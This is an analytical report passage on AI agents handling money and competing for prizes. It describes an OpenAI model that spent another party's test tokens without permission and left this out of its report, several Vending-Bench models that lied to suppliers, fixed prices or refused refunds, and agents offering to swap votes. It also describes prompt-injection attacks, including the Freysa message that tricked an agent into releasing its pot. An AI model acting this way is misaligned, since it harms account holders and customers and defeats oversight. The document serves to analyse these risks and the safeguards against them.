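Circle's rule that every entrant must cast five votes made vote trading worse. Entrants could trade those five votes with no extra effort, and since there was no maximum, they could then trade more. Suppose the best project earns 12 votes on merit and an ordinary one earns 5. Eight successful swaps would put the ordinary project ahead, 13 to 12. If everybody swaps equally, the extra votes cancel out, but entrants still have a reason to keep swapping because anyone who stops falls behind.

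The game leaves out any preference for honest voting. An agent that follows the judging criteria would refuse to swap votes with a poor project, and an agent may want to reward a better project it has found. A contest with enough such agents could still work despite some vote trading, but the prize itself gave agents no reason to vote honestly.

### What might have prevented it

Circle suggests that future organisers explicitly tell agents not to collude and see whether that helps. This is easy to do, and it would stop models from treating the lack of a ban as permission. But many agents ignored clear instructions about titles and tracks, so there is little reason to expect all of them to follow this one.

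A ban on vote swapping works better if the organiser disqualifies agents it catches. An agent with a 5 percent chance of winning the $10,000 prize can expect $500 on average. If ten swaps would raise its chance to 15 percent, worth $1,500, swapping still pays unless the organiser catches it at least two-thirds of the time. An agent with no chance of winning honestly loses nothing if it is disqualified, so it gains on average from swapping unless it is certain to be caught.

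Automatic checks would have caught most of the simple mistakes. Software could have immediately rejected invented tracks, self-votes and repeated votes, and told each entrant how many votes it still had to cast. Agents would not have wasted 499 votes on invalid entries, and the leading projects might have remained eligible. In its own hackathon that month, Colosseum required separate fields for details such as the technical approach and the business model. When it added six required fields partway through, it extended the deadline and let entrants update their submissions. Checking was harder for Circle because its votes were ordinary comments on someone else's website, but a program that read the comments and replied to faulty ones would have helped.

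Such checks can't detect a swapped vote, since it looks the same as an honest one. An organiser can look for pairs of entrants that voted for each other. If 200 entrants each voted for five others at random, about a dozen such pairs would occur by chance, so a hundred would be suspicious. However, agents with good projects may honestly vote for each other, and three agents can avoid detection by voting in a ring, with A voting for B, B for C and C for A. An owner with several accounts doesn't need a partner, and *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes groups of puppet accounts on Moltbook that a few operators appear to have run.

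Secret ballots would keep A from checking whether B had kept its promise. In the game above, B has no reason to break its promise, so secrecy alone changes little. In a real contest, B would rather not help a strong rival in its own track. It could promise A a vote but secretly vote for a hopeless project, and A would have less reason to trade if it expected this. But secrecy would also let every entrant vote for hopeless projects to protect its own chances. Outsiders would lose the public record of votes and the reasons for them, and would have to trust Circle's count.

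Outside judges remove the motive to trade votes more directly, because they have no entry in the contest that needs votes. In Colosseum's hackathon, people could vote for projects through their X accounts, but a panel chose the winners. Votes affected only a project's visibility, so swapping them could bring it attention but not the prize. But judging Circle's 204 submissions at 20 minutes each would have taken 68 hours. A panel of agents would be quicker, but an entrant could put a prompt injection in a project's text to make them give it top marks. Any outside panel would also have ended Circle's experiment in letting the entrants decide.

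Random assignment would have let entrants remain judges while making it hard to trade votes. Each agent would score five projects that the organiser picked at random, and no other votes would count. With 200 entrants, the chance that two given agents would be assigned each other's projects is about 1 in 1,600, so two agents that agreed to trade votes would almost never be able to do so. Agents could still give their rivals low scores, and an owner with many accounts would sometimes be assigned one of its own projects. The organiser could limit the damage by ignoring the highest and lowest score for each project.

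None of these measures would keep people from posing as agents. Colosseum refused to pay prizes for projects that no human had claimed, but a claim identifies an owner without showing who wrote the code or the posts. This may not matter much for protecting the prize money, because a swapped vote distorts the result whether a person or an agent arranged it. But an organiser that wants to learn what agents do by themselves would probably have to run them on its own computers, with instructions it can read.

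## The ERC-8004 registry: fake identities and fake reviews

A platform that lets strangers' agents trade or compete for prizes may know little about them beyond their wallet addresses. An address doesn't show whether an agent has lost a previous customer's savings, or whether 200 entrants belong to 200 owners or to one. ERC-8004, a proposed standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, is meant to solve this by giving agents a public record that any platform can read. So far, most of the reviews in that record are unreliable.

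The standard defines three registries, each a contract on the blockchain:

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists its services, and the registry also holds its payment address.
- The reputation registry stores scores from other addresses. Each score can carry two labels for what it measures and a link to evidence, such as proof of payment.
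- The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats a task with money at stake.

Validation would probably be the most informative part of ERC-8004 for a platform, but there was no sign of it on the main networks by mid-May 2026, which leaves identities and reviews. The identity token is transferable, so a buyer can acquire an agent's good reviews along with it. An owner can also change the model or prompt behind the token at any time.

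### What the registries contain

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 identity and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 reviews. The researchers work at Imperial College London, Ohio State, Bristol, Manchester and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Three of them had earlier written a paper with one of the standard's designers, so hostility to the project is unlikely to explain their harsh conclusions.

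Most of the agents exist only as registry entries. About 7 percent had a valid file and at least one declared service: 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base. A declared service may not work, so the share of working agents could be lower. The same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears on 49,187 agents, more than a quarter of the total. Some of these may be copies that a company registered for its customers.

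Any address except the agent's owner or authorised operator can post a review, and the contract doesn't check whether the reviewer has ever used the agent. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of reviews, depending on the blockchain, cite neither a payment nor a task. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a typical case from June, in which the reviewer gave an agent on Base a score of 88 under the label "sybil-resistance" and attached no supporting document.

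To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet normally needs someone to send it cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees. If wallet A funded B and B funded C, the method groups all three, and it flags reviewers whose funding leads back to the same source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Flagged reviewers | Reviews from flagged reviewers | Rated agents | Rated agents with no other reviews |
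|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 1,559 | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 4,310 | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 28,592 | 86.8% |

*The 86% Problem*, a note from SENTINEL, a company with a rival trust service, says that 59 to 91 percent of reviewers showed coordinated behaviour and that up to 86.8 percent of rated agents had no valid feedback left. Both figures match the paper, but the 86.8 percent applies only to Base. On Ethereum the share was 15.8 percent. Across the three blockchains combined it was about 82 percent, because Base has most of the rated agents. Feedback counts as "valid" if the method did not flag the reviewer, so even the remaining reviews may not come from real customers.

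### How reliable are the flags?

Two wallets with the same first funder don't necessarily have the same owner, because a cryptocurrency exchange sends money to thousands of unrelated customers. The researchers excluded funding that came through smart contracts, but the paper doesn't say whether they also excluded exchanges' wallets.

One result suggests that the method may flag some real customers. On Base, 770 reviews cited a payment, and 713 of those came from flagged reviewers. But 669 of the 770 gave a code that the researchers could match to a real transfer, nearly all through one marketplace's escrow account. At least 612 reviews from flagged reviewers therefore cited a real payment. The paper doesn't establish whether these reviewers were colluding wallets that paid one another, people who copied codes from others' payments, or genuine users whose wallets the same company had funded.

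The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three-quarters of the reviews on that blockchain, and 73 percent of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them made no transactions after that. Those 80 wallets got their first money through a smart contract, so looking for a common funder can miss coordinated reviewers as well as flag innocent ones. RNWY's *9 Wallets, 19,792 Flags* (2026) also reports that a few wallets account for a great deal of suspicious activity, but RNWY is a vendor relying on its own scoring.

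Coordinated reviews can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, reviews flagged as coordinated raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of these reviews may come from software filling the registry with scores rather than from owners promoting their agents.

The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but there is another reason not to rely on these reviews. On Base, 94 percent of reviewers had never sent the kind of USDC transfer used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request. A platform would have little reason to trust their scores even if each reviewer were a different person.

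### Why cheap identities defeat a score

The reputation contract returns the plain average of whichever reviews a platform selects, and it accepts scores as large as 10³⁸. If an agent has *n* reviews averaging *m*, a single review with a score of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to any target *t*. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, so one review of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

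Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 stops that trick, but an attacker can still raise an agent's average by posting perfect scores. Moving the average of *n* reviews from *m* to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect scores, so an agent with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90. The typical agent in the study needed only one. Posting that review cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the typical agent with traceable income had received $0.70.

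Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead, because one extreme score can't move it far. An attacker then needs roughly as many fake reviews as there are honest ones. Agents on Base have 4.3 reviews on average, so five fake reviews would often be enough. These would cost under two cents, plus the cost of funding the wallets.

The standard's designers warn that unfiltered averages invite Sybil attacks, and they leave each platform to choose which reviewers to count. But to choose, a platform needs to know which reviewers are independent, and a new platform is unlikely to know.

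Theorists have studied whether any scoring rule could do better. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, restate a theorem that Seuken and Parkes published in 2011. It concerns networks whose members do work for one another, such as sharing files, and score each other based on reports of that work. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- If a chain of reported work connects you to someone, you give that person a positive score.
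- Adding an identity with no connections changes nobody's score.
- Scores depend on the pattern of connections, not on anyone's name.

Together, these assumptions make a profitable attack possible, even though each sounds reasonable. Suppose Ben has done some work for Ann. If Cara then does enough work for Ben, the chain from Ann to Cara gives Cara a good score, and Ann will do work for her. Ben can instead invent an identity, Dan, and report that Dan did that work for him. The pattern of connections is the same, so Dan must get the score that Cara would have had. Ann now works for Dan, and Ben gets the benefit even though Dan has done nothing.

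One way around the theorem is to drop the third assumption. Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that some scoring rules can resist Sybil attacks if they treat members differently, for example by measuring everyone's reputation from the position of one trusted member. Somebody then has to choose that trusted member. MolTrust, a company that scores agents, gives some named agents a guaranteed minimum score, including 80 out of 100 for its own "Ambassador".

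Stannat and colleagues instead question how the theorem counts costs. Ben had to do real work for Ann before the attack, but the original proof treated his cost as zero. Once that work counts, the theorem no longer holds as stated, and Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. However, the new standard only requires that the attacker's gain divided by the cost has some limit, no matter how many fake identities the attacker creates. A system could meet it and still let an attacker gain a thousand times what the attack cost.

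A contest decided by votes is even easier to attack, since every identity counts equally and needs no history. Suppose a fake identity costs $2 and the strongest rival for a $10,000 prize has 60 votes. An attacker can buy 61 identities for $122 and win, for a return of about 82 times the cost. The attack would stay profitable unless each identity cost at least $164. But an honest entrant with a 1 in 200 chance of winning would win only $50 on average, so a $164 fee would drive away most of the people the organiser wants.

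### What the defences cost

Limiting a contest to one entry per wallet does little to stop one person from entering many times. A wallet's secret key is essentially a random number that software can generate in a fraction of a second without registering it anywhere, so one person can create 61 wallets almost as easily as one. Owners can also get around ERC-8004's ban on reviewing their own agents by posting the review from a new wallet. A limit per wallet can also exclude honest users when a company registers agents for them. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

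Other defences cost the attacker more, but they also impose costs on honest entrants.

| Defence | What an attacker needs for 61 votes | Cost to honest entrants |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 deposit per identity | $3,050, which comes back unless the organiser detects the fraud | Money tied up until the contest ends |
| Verified owners | An owner willing to link 61 agents to a real name | An identity check and no anonymous entry |
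| One entry per person | 60 accomplices | A check that recognises repeat entrants, and no second agent |
| Votes weighted by real payments | Spending at businesses the attacker doesn't control | Little influence for newcomers |

A deposit works only if the organiser can detect cheating. Without a deposit, the $122 attack is profitable unless the organiser catches it about 99 percent of the time. With a $50 deposit per identity, forfeited if the attacker is caught, the break-even detection rate falls to about 76 percent. Abbababa (2026), an agent marketplace, lets agents put up assets to raise their reputation, on the grounds that an attacker's capital is finite. But this also lets richer owners buy their agents better reputations, regardless of how well the agents work.

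Verifying owners makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't limit the number of agents unless the rules set a limit. Abbababa also gives credit for old, active accounts on sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. This is less intrusive than checking a passport, but an attacker might buy old accounts, and honest newcomers may not have any.

Newer credentials can reduce the loss of privacy. Investing News' *Proof and Circle Show How AI Agents Can Prove Who They Act*, an October 2026 press release, describes a demonstration in which an agent proves only the facts a merchant asks for and shows its owner's signed approval of the purchase. The merchant doesn't receive a full copy of the owner's identity document, but the owner must still give identity details to the company that issues the credential. Proof sells identity checks and Circle wants agents to pay in USDC,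 so both would gain if such checks became routine.

Enforcing one entry per person is harder to reconcile with privacy than proving that an entrant is an adult, because the platform has to recognise the same person when they come back. To do that, it needs a fixed marker for each person, and if platforms share the marker, they can track that person's activity. An issuer could limit this tracking by giving each person a different code for every contest. People who lack documents or refuse a biometric scan would still be unable to enter.

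The rule doesn't make cheating impossible either. If 60 people each lent their identity for $20, the attack would cost about $1,300, far less than the prize. Separate owners could also swap votes, as some agents offered to do in the Moltbook hackathon.

### Using payments as evidence

Weighting reputation by real payments avoids identity checks. Circle published a post about this approach on 13 November 2026, according to Cryptured's *Circle Anduin Research Tests Payment-Based Reputation* (2026). Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle wrote the underlying paper, *Anduin* (2026), using data on 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026. Most were in USDC, which Circle issues, so Circle benefits if marketplaces come to rely on payment records.

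Anduin ranks sellers separately for each buyer, starting from sellers the buyer has already paid. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $10. Another wallet has paid the same service $4 and a new seller $50. The new seller gets $4 of credit through that wallet, the smallest of the three amounts. An attacker that moves $1 million between its own wallets still gets only $1 of credit if it has paid the translation service $1. In the strictest version, a seller's total credit can't exceed the $10 the buyer has spent. Many sellers then tie, so Ramji and colleagues also tried looser versions.

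For 23.6 percent of buyers, the seller ranked first by the best of these methods was the one they paid next, compared with 3.7 percent when sellers were ranked by their number of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers' rankings, manipulation cost 20 percent of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 percent under a common method that counts customers the sellers share.

This is a large improvement, but the sums can be small. The average buyer in the full dataset spent about $37, and 20 percent of that is about $7.50. The 813 test buyers may have spent more, but an attacker hoping for one large order could easily afford several times $7.50.

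SENTINEL argues that requiring a purchase before a review won't stop fake praise, because colluding agents can trade among themselves for pennies. This objection holds for a system that simply counts purchases, but Anduin gives no credit for money that stays within the attacker's group. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar principle to authorising payments. As an alternative, SENTINEL proposes recording whether sellers delivered what buyers paid for, but colluding agents could presumably produce those records cheaply too.

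Anduin's protection assumes that the attacker controls no seller the buyer already uses and cannot recover money paid to outside sellers. Cryptured notes that refunds or collusion could change the result. For example, an attacker that ran a popular, cheap service could pay itself through that service and get the money back. The test measured whether the method predicted a purchase, not whether the buyer got good service. Payment history is also of little use in a hackathon, where most projects are new and have no customers.

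## Wallet incidents: money given away, leaked or taken without permission

An agent can lose everything in its wallet without making a bad trade, by paying the wrong amount, revealing the wallet's secret key, or following orders from an outsider who has taken over its controls. DX Terminal Pro's vaults allowed only swaps, which ruled out most of these losses, but many agents use ordinary wallets that can pay any address.

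A bank can freeze an account and often reverse a mistaken payment. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that a blockchain has only a few points of control. An exchange that checks its customers' identities can refuse to turn stolen coins into dollars, and issuers of dollar tokens such as USDC can freeze those tokens. Neither measure does much against a thief who takes ether and avoids such exchanges, so an owner has to rely mainly on limits that apply before a payment is made.

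### Lobstar Wilde gives away its tokens

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched an agent called Lobstar Wilde around 20 February 2026. He gave it an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana network. According to ForkLog, the agent's task was to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, gave the agent about 5 percent of the supply, and directed trading fees to its wallet.

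The agent got into the habit of giving LOBSTAR tokens worth a few hundred dollars to people who begged for money on X. On 22 February, a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent him all 52.4 million of its tokens.

In a post quoted by the crypto news site HodlFM, an X user called Branch blamed a unit error. Blockchains record token amounts as whole numbers of tiny units, which software converts using the token's number of decimal places. LOBSTAR has six decimal places and SOL has nine, so confusing the two would make an amount wrong by a factor of 1,000. On this theory, the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but sent 52.439 million.

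Pash, writing as pashpashpash, gives a different explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He says the agent's session crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. He started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it picked up the habit of giving tokens to beggars, but it didn't learn that it already owned about 52 million LOBSTAR tokens. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only afterward, and assumed it had just bought the whole balance.

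Pash's account fits the evidence better, because the agent sent everything it had. A unit error would have multiplied the intended gift by 1,000, and the result would have equaled the wallet's balance only by coincidence. Branch's figure of 52,439 isn't independent evidence, since it appears to be the amount sent divided by 1,000. At the prices behind the published valuations, that many tokens would have been worth between $250 and $442, which only roughly matches the value of 4 SOL.

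Anyone can check part of Pash's version of events on the blockchain, which should show a balance of about 52 million tokens, then a purchase of about $300, then the transfer. The blockchain can't show why the agent misread its balance, but Pash holds the logs that might explain it.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt. HodlFM found no confirmation, but there was a possible motive, because the agent's wallet earned fees whenever people traded LOBSTAR. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports about $42 million in trading within 24 hours. Pash said the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. However, the profit is weak evidence that anyone planned the incident.

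### Why $250,000 in tokens fetched $40,000

The agent valued the gift at a quarter of a million dollars, HodlFM at $441,788 and Pash at roughly $450,000. Each figure is the number of tokens multiplied by a price that was changing fast. The lowest valuation implies about 0.5 cents per token and the highest about 0.86 cents. HodlFM reports that LOBSTAR later rose from 0.38 cents to around 1.1 cents.

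The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. The quoted price applied to a small trade, and there weren't enough buyers to take 52 million tokens near that price.

This effect can be large in the simplest kind of trading pool, the one in the DX Terminal Pro examples. If a pool holds *X* dollars' worth of SOL and someone sells tokens worth *V* dollars at the current price, the seller receives *V*/(1 + *V*/*X*) dollars before fees. However high the quoted value *V*, the seller can't receive more than the pool's *X* dollars. If *V* is $250,000 and the seller receives $40,000, *X* must be about $48,000. If *V* is $442,000 and the seller receives the same amount, *X* must be about $44,000.

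This formula implies a price fall of at least 97 percent, but HodlFM's figures suggest around 90 percent, so other buyers probably came in during the sale. Still, $40,000 is a much better estimate of what the agent gave away than $450,000. Nearly all of the tokens had themselves been a gift, and the $50,000 that Pash put in wasn't part of the transfer.

A $500 cap on each payment would have blocked the transfer without affecting the agent's usual gifts. The cap would have needed to cover every token in the wallet, since a cap on SOL alone would not have stopped a transfer of LOBSTAR. It would have worked at any token price from 0.38 to 1.1 cents, because $500 buys only about 45,000 to 132,000 LOBSTAR at those prices, far fewer than the 52 million transferred.

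Pash had told the agent to "make no mistakes", but that is only text for the model to read. SolanaFloor reports that he preferred to give agents desires and autonomy rather than tell them what not to do. A cap in the harness fits that approach because it adds nothing to the agent's instructions or personality.

### Owockibot's key and aixbt's control panel

In early 2026, Owockibot, an agent named after Kevin Owocki, co-founder of the funding platform Gitcoin, published the secret key to its own wallet and lost about $2,100. The loss was small because the wallet held little money. Keeping the balance low acts as a crude spending cap.

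A spending cap in Owockibot's harness would have done nothing once the key was public, because anyone with the key can sign payments with their own software and bypass the agent's checks. Keeping the key outside the model would have prevented the loss. In that design, a separate signing service holds the key and signs or refuses each payment the agent requests. Because the key never appears in the model's input or files, the model can't publish it by mistake or be tricked into publishing it.

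Aixbt, an agent that posts about cryptocurrencies on X, lost more in March 2025. HodlFM reports that an attacker broke into the dashboard its operators used to control it and prompted the agent to send $106,200 worth of ether. HodlFM doesn't explain how the attacker got in. If its report is right, the main failure was in the dashboard's security, though Marino and Juels call this a command injection attack, which could suggest that someone fooled the model with a clever message. The model received the order through the same channel as its real operators' orders, so even a much more capable model might have obeyed.

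Keeping the key outside the model wouldn't have prevented the aixbt payment, because the signing service would have received what looked like a normal request. A list of approved recipients would have stopped it, as long as the attacker couldn't add an address to the list from the same dashboard. Changes to the list therefore need a separate login, ideally on another device.

### Games in which people paid to persuade an agent

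Some games have also invited people to persuade agents to give away their money. In the best known, which ran in November 2024, an agent called Freysa controlled a pot of ether and had instructions never to release it. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever convinced it to release the pot could keep it. The fee started at $10 and rose to about $450, and most of each fee went into the pot.

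The first 481 messages failed. The 482nd told the model that its function for approving transfers was for incoming payments, then offered a donation of $100. The model called the function to accept the donation, and the pot of about $47,000 went to the sender.

An agent that refuses almost every attempt to take its money can still lose it. If each message has a 0.2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 482 messages succeeds is about 62 percent. Freysa's players could also learn from earlier messages, which probably made later attempts better.

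Everyone who paid knew the rules, so no one needed protection from losing the pot. If the same agent had been guarding a customer's savings, the simplest protection would have been to remove the transfer function from its harness, so that even a persuasive message couldn't make it send the money.

### OpenAI's model uses another party's test wallet

Unlike the incidents above, which involved the agents' own wallets, an incident on 26 June 2026 involved an OpenAI research model using someone else's. OpenAI published a report about it on its Alignment Research Blog in October, and Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the report at length. Other outlets rely on it too, so OpenAI is effectively the only source.

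An OpenAI model had to update a prototype of a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Putting code on the network costs a fee in test tokens, but OpenAI had given the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend any tokens. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model first tried to get free tokens from services that offer them to developers. When that failed, it found another party's wallet with enough tokens and paid the fees from it.

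The model's written reasoning considered whether this was ethical, then concluded that the tokens were effectively abandoned and had no value. The model finished the task but mentioned neither the wallet nor the spending in its final report to the user. OpenAI found the case on 25 September, 91 days later, while auditing earlier runs.

The financial harm was close to zero. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the model didn't move the tokens to a wallet of its own and only charged network fees to the account. The word "robbed" in Grigera Naón's headline therefore overstates what happened. Test tokens still have some use to a developer, as the model's failure to get any for free shows. The holder also hadn't agreed to pay, regardless of what the tokens were worth.

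OpenAI concludes, fairly given the reasoning it published, that a model may decide for itself that an action will do little harm and take it without the wallet owner's consent. It would be much more dangerous if a model decided that a small amount of real money was abandoned too, though this case doesn't show that it would. The model's argument rested partly on the tokens having no value, so it might have stopped if they had been worth something.

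It is also unclear whether the model meant to hide what it had done. Summaries of long tasks leave out many things, and the published reasoning quoted in the press contains no plan to conceal the spending. However, The Paypers reports that OpenAI disclosed another case in which a model from the same GPT-5.6 Sol family put instructions into task summaries to conceal mistakes from users. That makes an innocent omission somewhat less likely. OpenAI warned that its disclosures don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

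The limit that fits this case is to keep keys outside the model and make the signing service its only route to the network. The service would sign only for wallets the user owns, and the harness would block any transaction the model signed itself. With no wallet assigned, the model would have had to report that it couldn't pay the fee. A spending cap on the user's own wallet would have been irrelevant because the user hadn't supplied one, and a rule requiring human confirmation above, say, $1,000 wouldn't have applied to worthless tokens.

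OpenAI chose a broader version of this and now prevents live internet access in similar runs. It also says it monitors all traffic and alerts security staff if a model gets online. Its developer guidance, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that monitoring can miss problems and recommends human approval for consequential actions. The monitoring it describes is also asynchronous, so a payment could settle before anyone reviews it.

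An owner shouldn't have to rely on an agent's summary to learn what the agent spent. Every payment in this case was on a public network, so software could list a run's transactions and attach them to the final report. A user would then have seen the fee on 26 June.

### What the limits cost

The table applies when the harness or signing service enforces each limit and neither the model nor an intruder in the control panel can change it.

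| Limit | Lobstar Wilde | Owockibot | aixbt | OpenAI's test wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 cap on daily payments | Blocks the transfer | No effect on a thief with the key | Limits the loss to $500 a day | No effect |
| Approved recipients only | Blocks the transfer | No effect on a thief with the key | Blocks the transfer | No effect if the model signs by itself |
| Key outside the model | No effect | Prevents the leak | No effect | Works if the model has no other route to the network |
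| Human confirmation above $1,000 | Works if the person spots the error | No effect on a thief with the key | Works if the attacker can't also confirm | No effect |

Some wallets are blockchain contracts that can enforce a spending cap or a list of allowed recipients on anyone who uses the agent's key. Such a cap would have limited Owockibot's thief to $500 a day until the owner replaced the key. But the owner has to trust the contract's code and needs a second, well-protected key to change the limits.

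A spending cap takes almost no time to check, but it also blocks sensible large payments. A trading agent with a $500 daily cap would need ten days to put $5,000 into a good opportunity. The cap also needs to limit total spending over a period, not just the size of each payment. With a limit of $1,000 per payment and no daily total, aixbt's attacker could have taken the same $106,200 in 107 payments, which software can send within minutes.

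Restricting an agent to approved recipients limits its autonomy more in some jobs than in others. An agent that trades on one exchange may need only that exchange on its list. Lobstar Wilde gave money to strangers, so Pash would have had to approve each new recipient, which would have ended the experiment in its original form.

A little experimental evidence supports such lists. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes 20 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku operated a wallet. Six of the ten tasks contained planted instructions that served an attacker. The models resisted most of these, but both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (bridges move tokens between blockchains). A list of approved addresses blocked the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack, two checks that relied on a language model's judgement let it through.

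One attack in a small test doesn't show how often model-based checks fail, and the agents knew they were on a research network. But the paper presents a more elaborate safeguard of its own, which also refused the deposit, so the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the simple list worked. An owner may not need an AI reviewer to stop payments to an unknown address.

Keeping keys outside the model slows the agent only slightly and still lets it make ordinary payments on its own. But the owner has to run the signing service or pay someone else to run it, and the agent can't trade if the service fails. If an outside company holds the key and can sign without the owner's consent, that company has custody of the money.

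Human confirmation is the slowest limit. Pash discovered that Lobstar Wilde's session had crashed only after the agent had been inactive for more than six hours, and a request for approval might have waited just as long. In Alpha Arena, where the harness called each model every two or three minutes, a six-hour wait would have spanned 120 to 180 calls. Raising the amount above which approval is required reduces the delay, but lets the agent move more money without approval. If the threshold is so low that the owner gets dozens of requests a day, they may start approving them without reading them.

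An owner who wants to keep the agent fast could accept some losses and arrange compensation. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent's provider deposit money behind a specific promise, such as never paying more than a set amount or never paying anyone outside an approved list. The harness records each action, and fingerprints of the record are regularly stored on a blockchain so that later changes can be detected. A user who files a claim receives a fixed payout from the deposit if an independent verifier finds that the agent broke the promise, or if the provider doesn't produce the records within three days.

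The Carnegie Mellon University researchers built a working version. Recording an action took less than 0.02 seconds, while an OpenClaw agent took about 3.8 seconds to choose and carry it out. Blockchain fees were less than a cent per session. The scheme would have done little for Pash, because he ran Lobstar Wilde himself and would have been claiming against his own deposit. It would be more useful to someone who had paid a company for an agent.

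It also pays users who deliberately trick an agent into breaking a promise. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think agents should keep to their rules even under attack, but it means users can win money by tricking any insured agent, as Freysa's players could. Users put down a deposit only when they file a claim, so failed attempts may cost them far less than Freysa's players paid. A large payout would attract many attempts, which gives the provider a reason to keep it small. The payout is also set in advance, so a user who lost $106,200 could receive only a fraction of that loss.

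## Vending-Bench Arena: whether competition for profit leads to deception and price-fixing

In Vending-Bench Arena, language models run rival vending machines for a simulated year and try to finish with as much money as possible. Several leading models have colluded with rivals to fix prices. In the newest round, in September 2026, none of the three models did so, but all of them lied to their suppliers.

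Andon Labs, the San Francisco startup that runs the contest, tests AI systems and publishes examples that it picks from very long transcripts. Publishing striking misconduct attracts attention to the company, so the examples may not be typical. Andon Labs has worked with Anthropic, but many of its harshest findings concern Anthropic's Claude models, so it doesn't seem to be protecting Anthropic.

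### How the contest works

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* sets out the rules of the single-player version. Each model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some simulated suppliers overcharge, change the terms or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

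The Arena puts several vending machines at one location. Agents can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each keeps its own score. Inc. Russia reports that in the July 2026 round, the models knew their rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms. They could also complain to a simulated management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that every complaint got the same automated reply and management never stepped in.

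The prompt tells each model that its primary goal is to maximise profit and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In spring 2026 it also told models to do whatever it took to maximise that balance. An employee given these instructions might reasonably conclude that the employer didn't care much about methods.

### Lies to suppliers

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the newest results. Each model played alone six times, and then all three competed against each other in four Arena games.

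| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Conduct besides lying to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods without paying for them; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Refused refunds to customers |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to rivals; made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy; refused most refunds |

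Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's input at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, Opus 5.5 clearly lied. It was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the false quote, which cut the cost of each soda by 26 percent. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices.

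Opus 5.5 had no rivals in the runs where it told both of those lies, and neither did Grok when it told the lie that Andon Labs quotes. This kind of deception therefore doesn't require competition between agents. A profit target and a supplier who can't check the claim seem to be enough. Andon Labs could test whether rivals make it worse by comparing the number of lies per negotiation in the two versions, but its published examples don't provide that comparison.

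An agent can score highly without lying. GPT-6 Astra, which leads the single-player ranking with an average of $15,515, never lied, according to Andon Labs. An agent can also pay refunds and still win. TechRepublic reports that over six Arena games in July, the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, refunded customers $655, while Claude Opus 5 refunded $8.54. Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game, or 1.5 percent of the roughly $7,400 that TechFeed gives as its final balance. Opus 5 finished with around $7,000.

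These comparisons make it hard for an owner to argue that an agent has to deceive people to keep up with its competitors. They don't show that honesty has no effect on profit, because Astra may be a better negotiator than Opus in general and might have made even more by lying.

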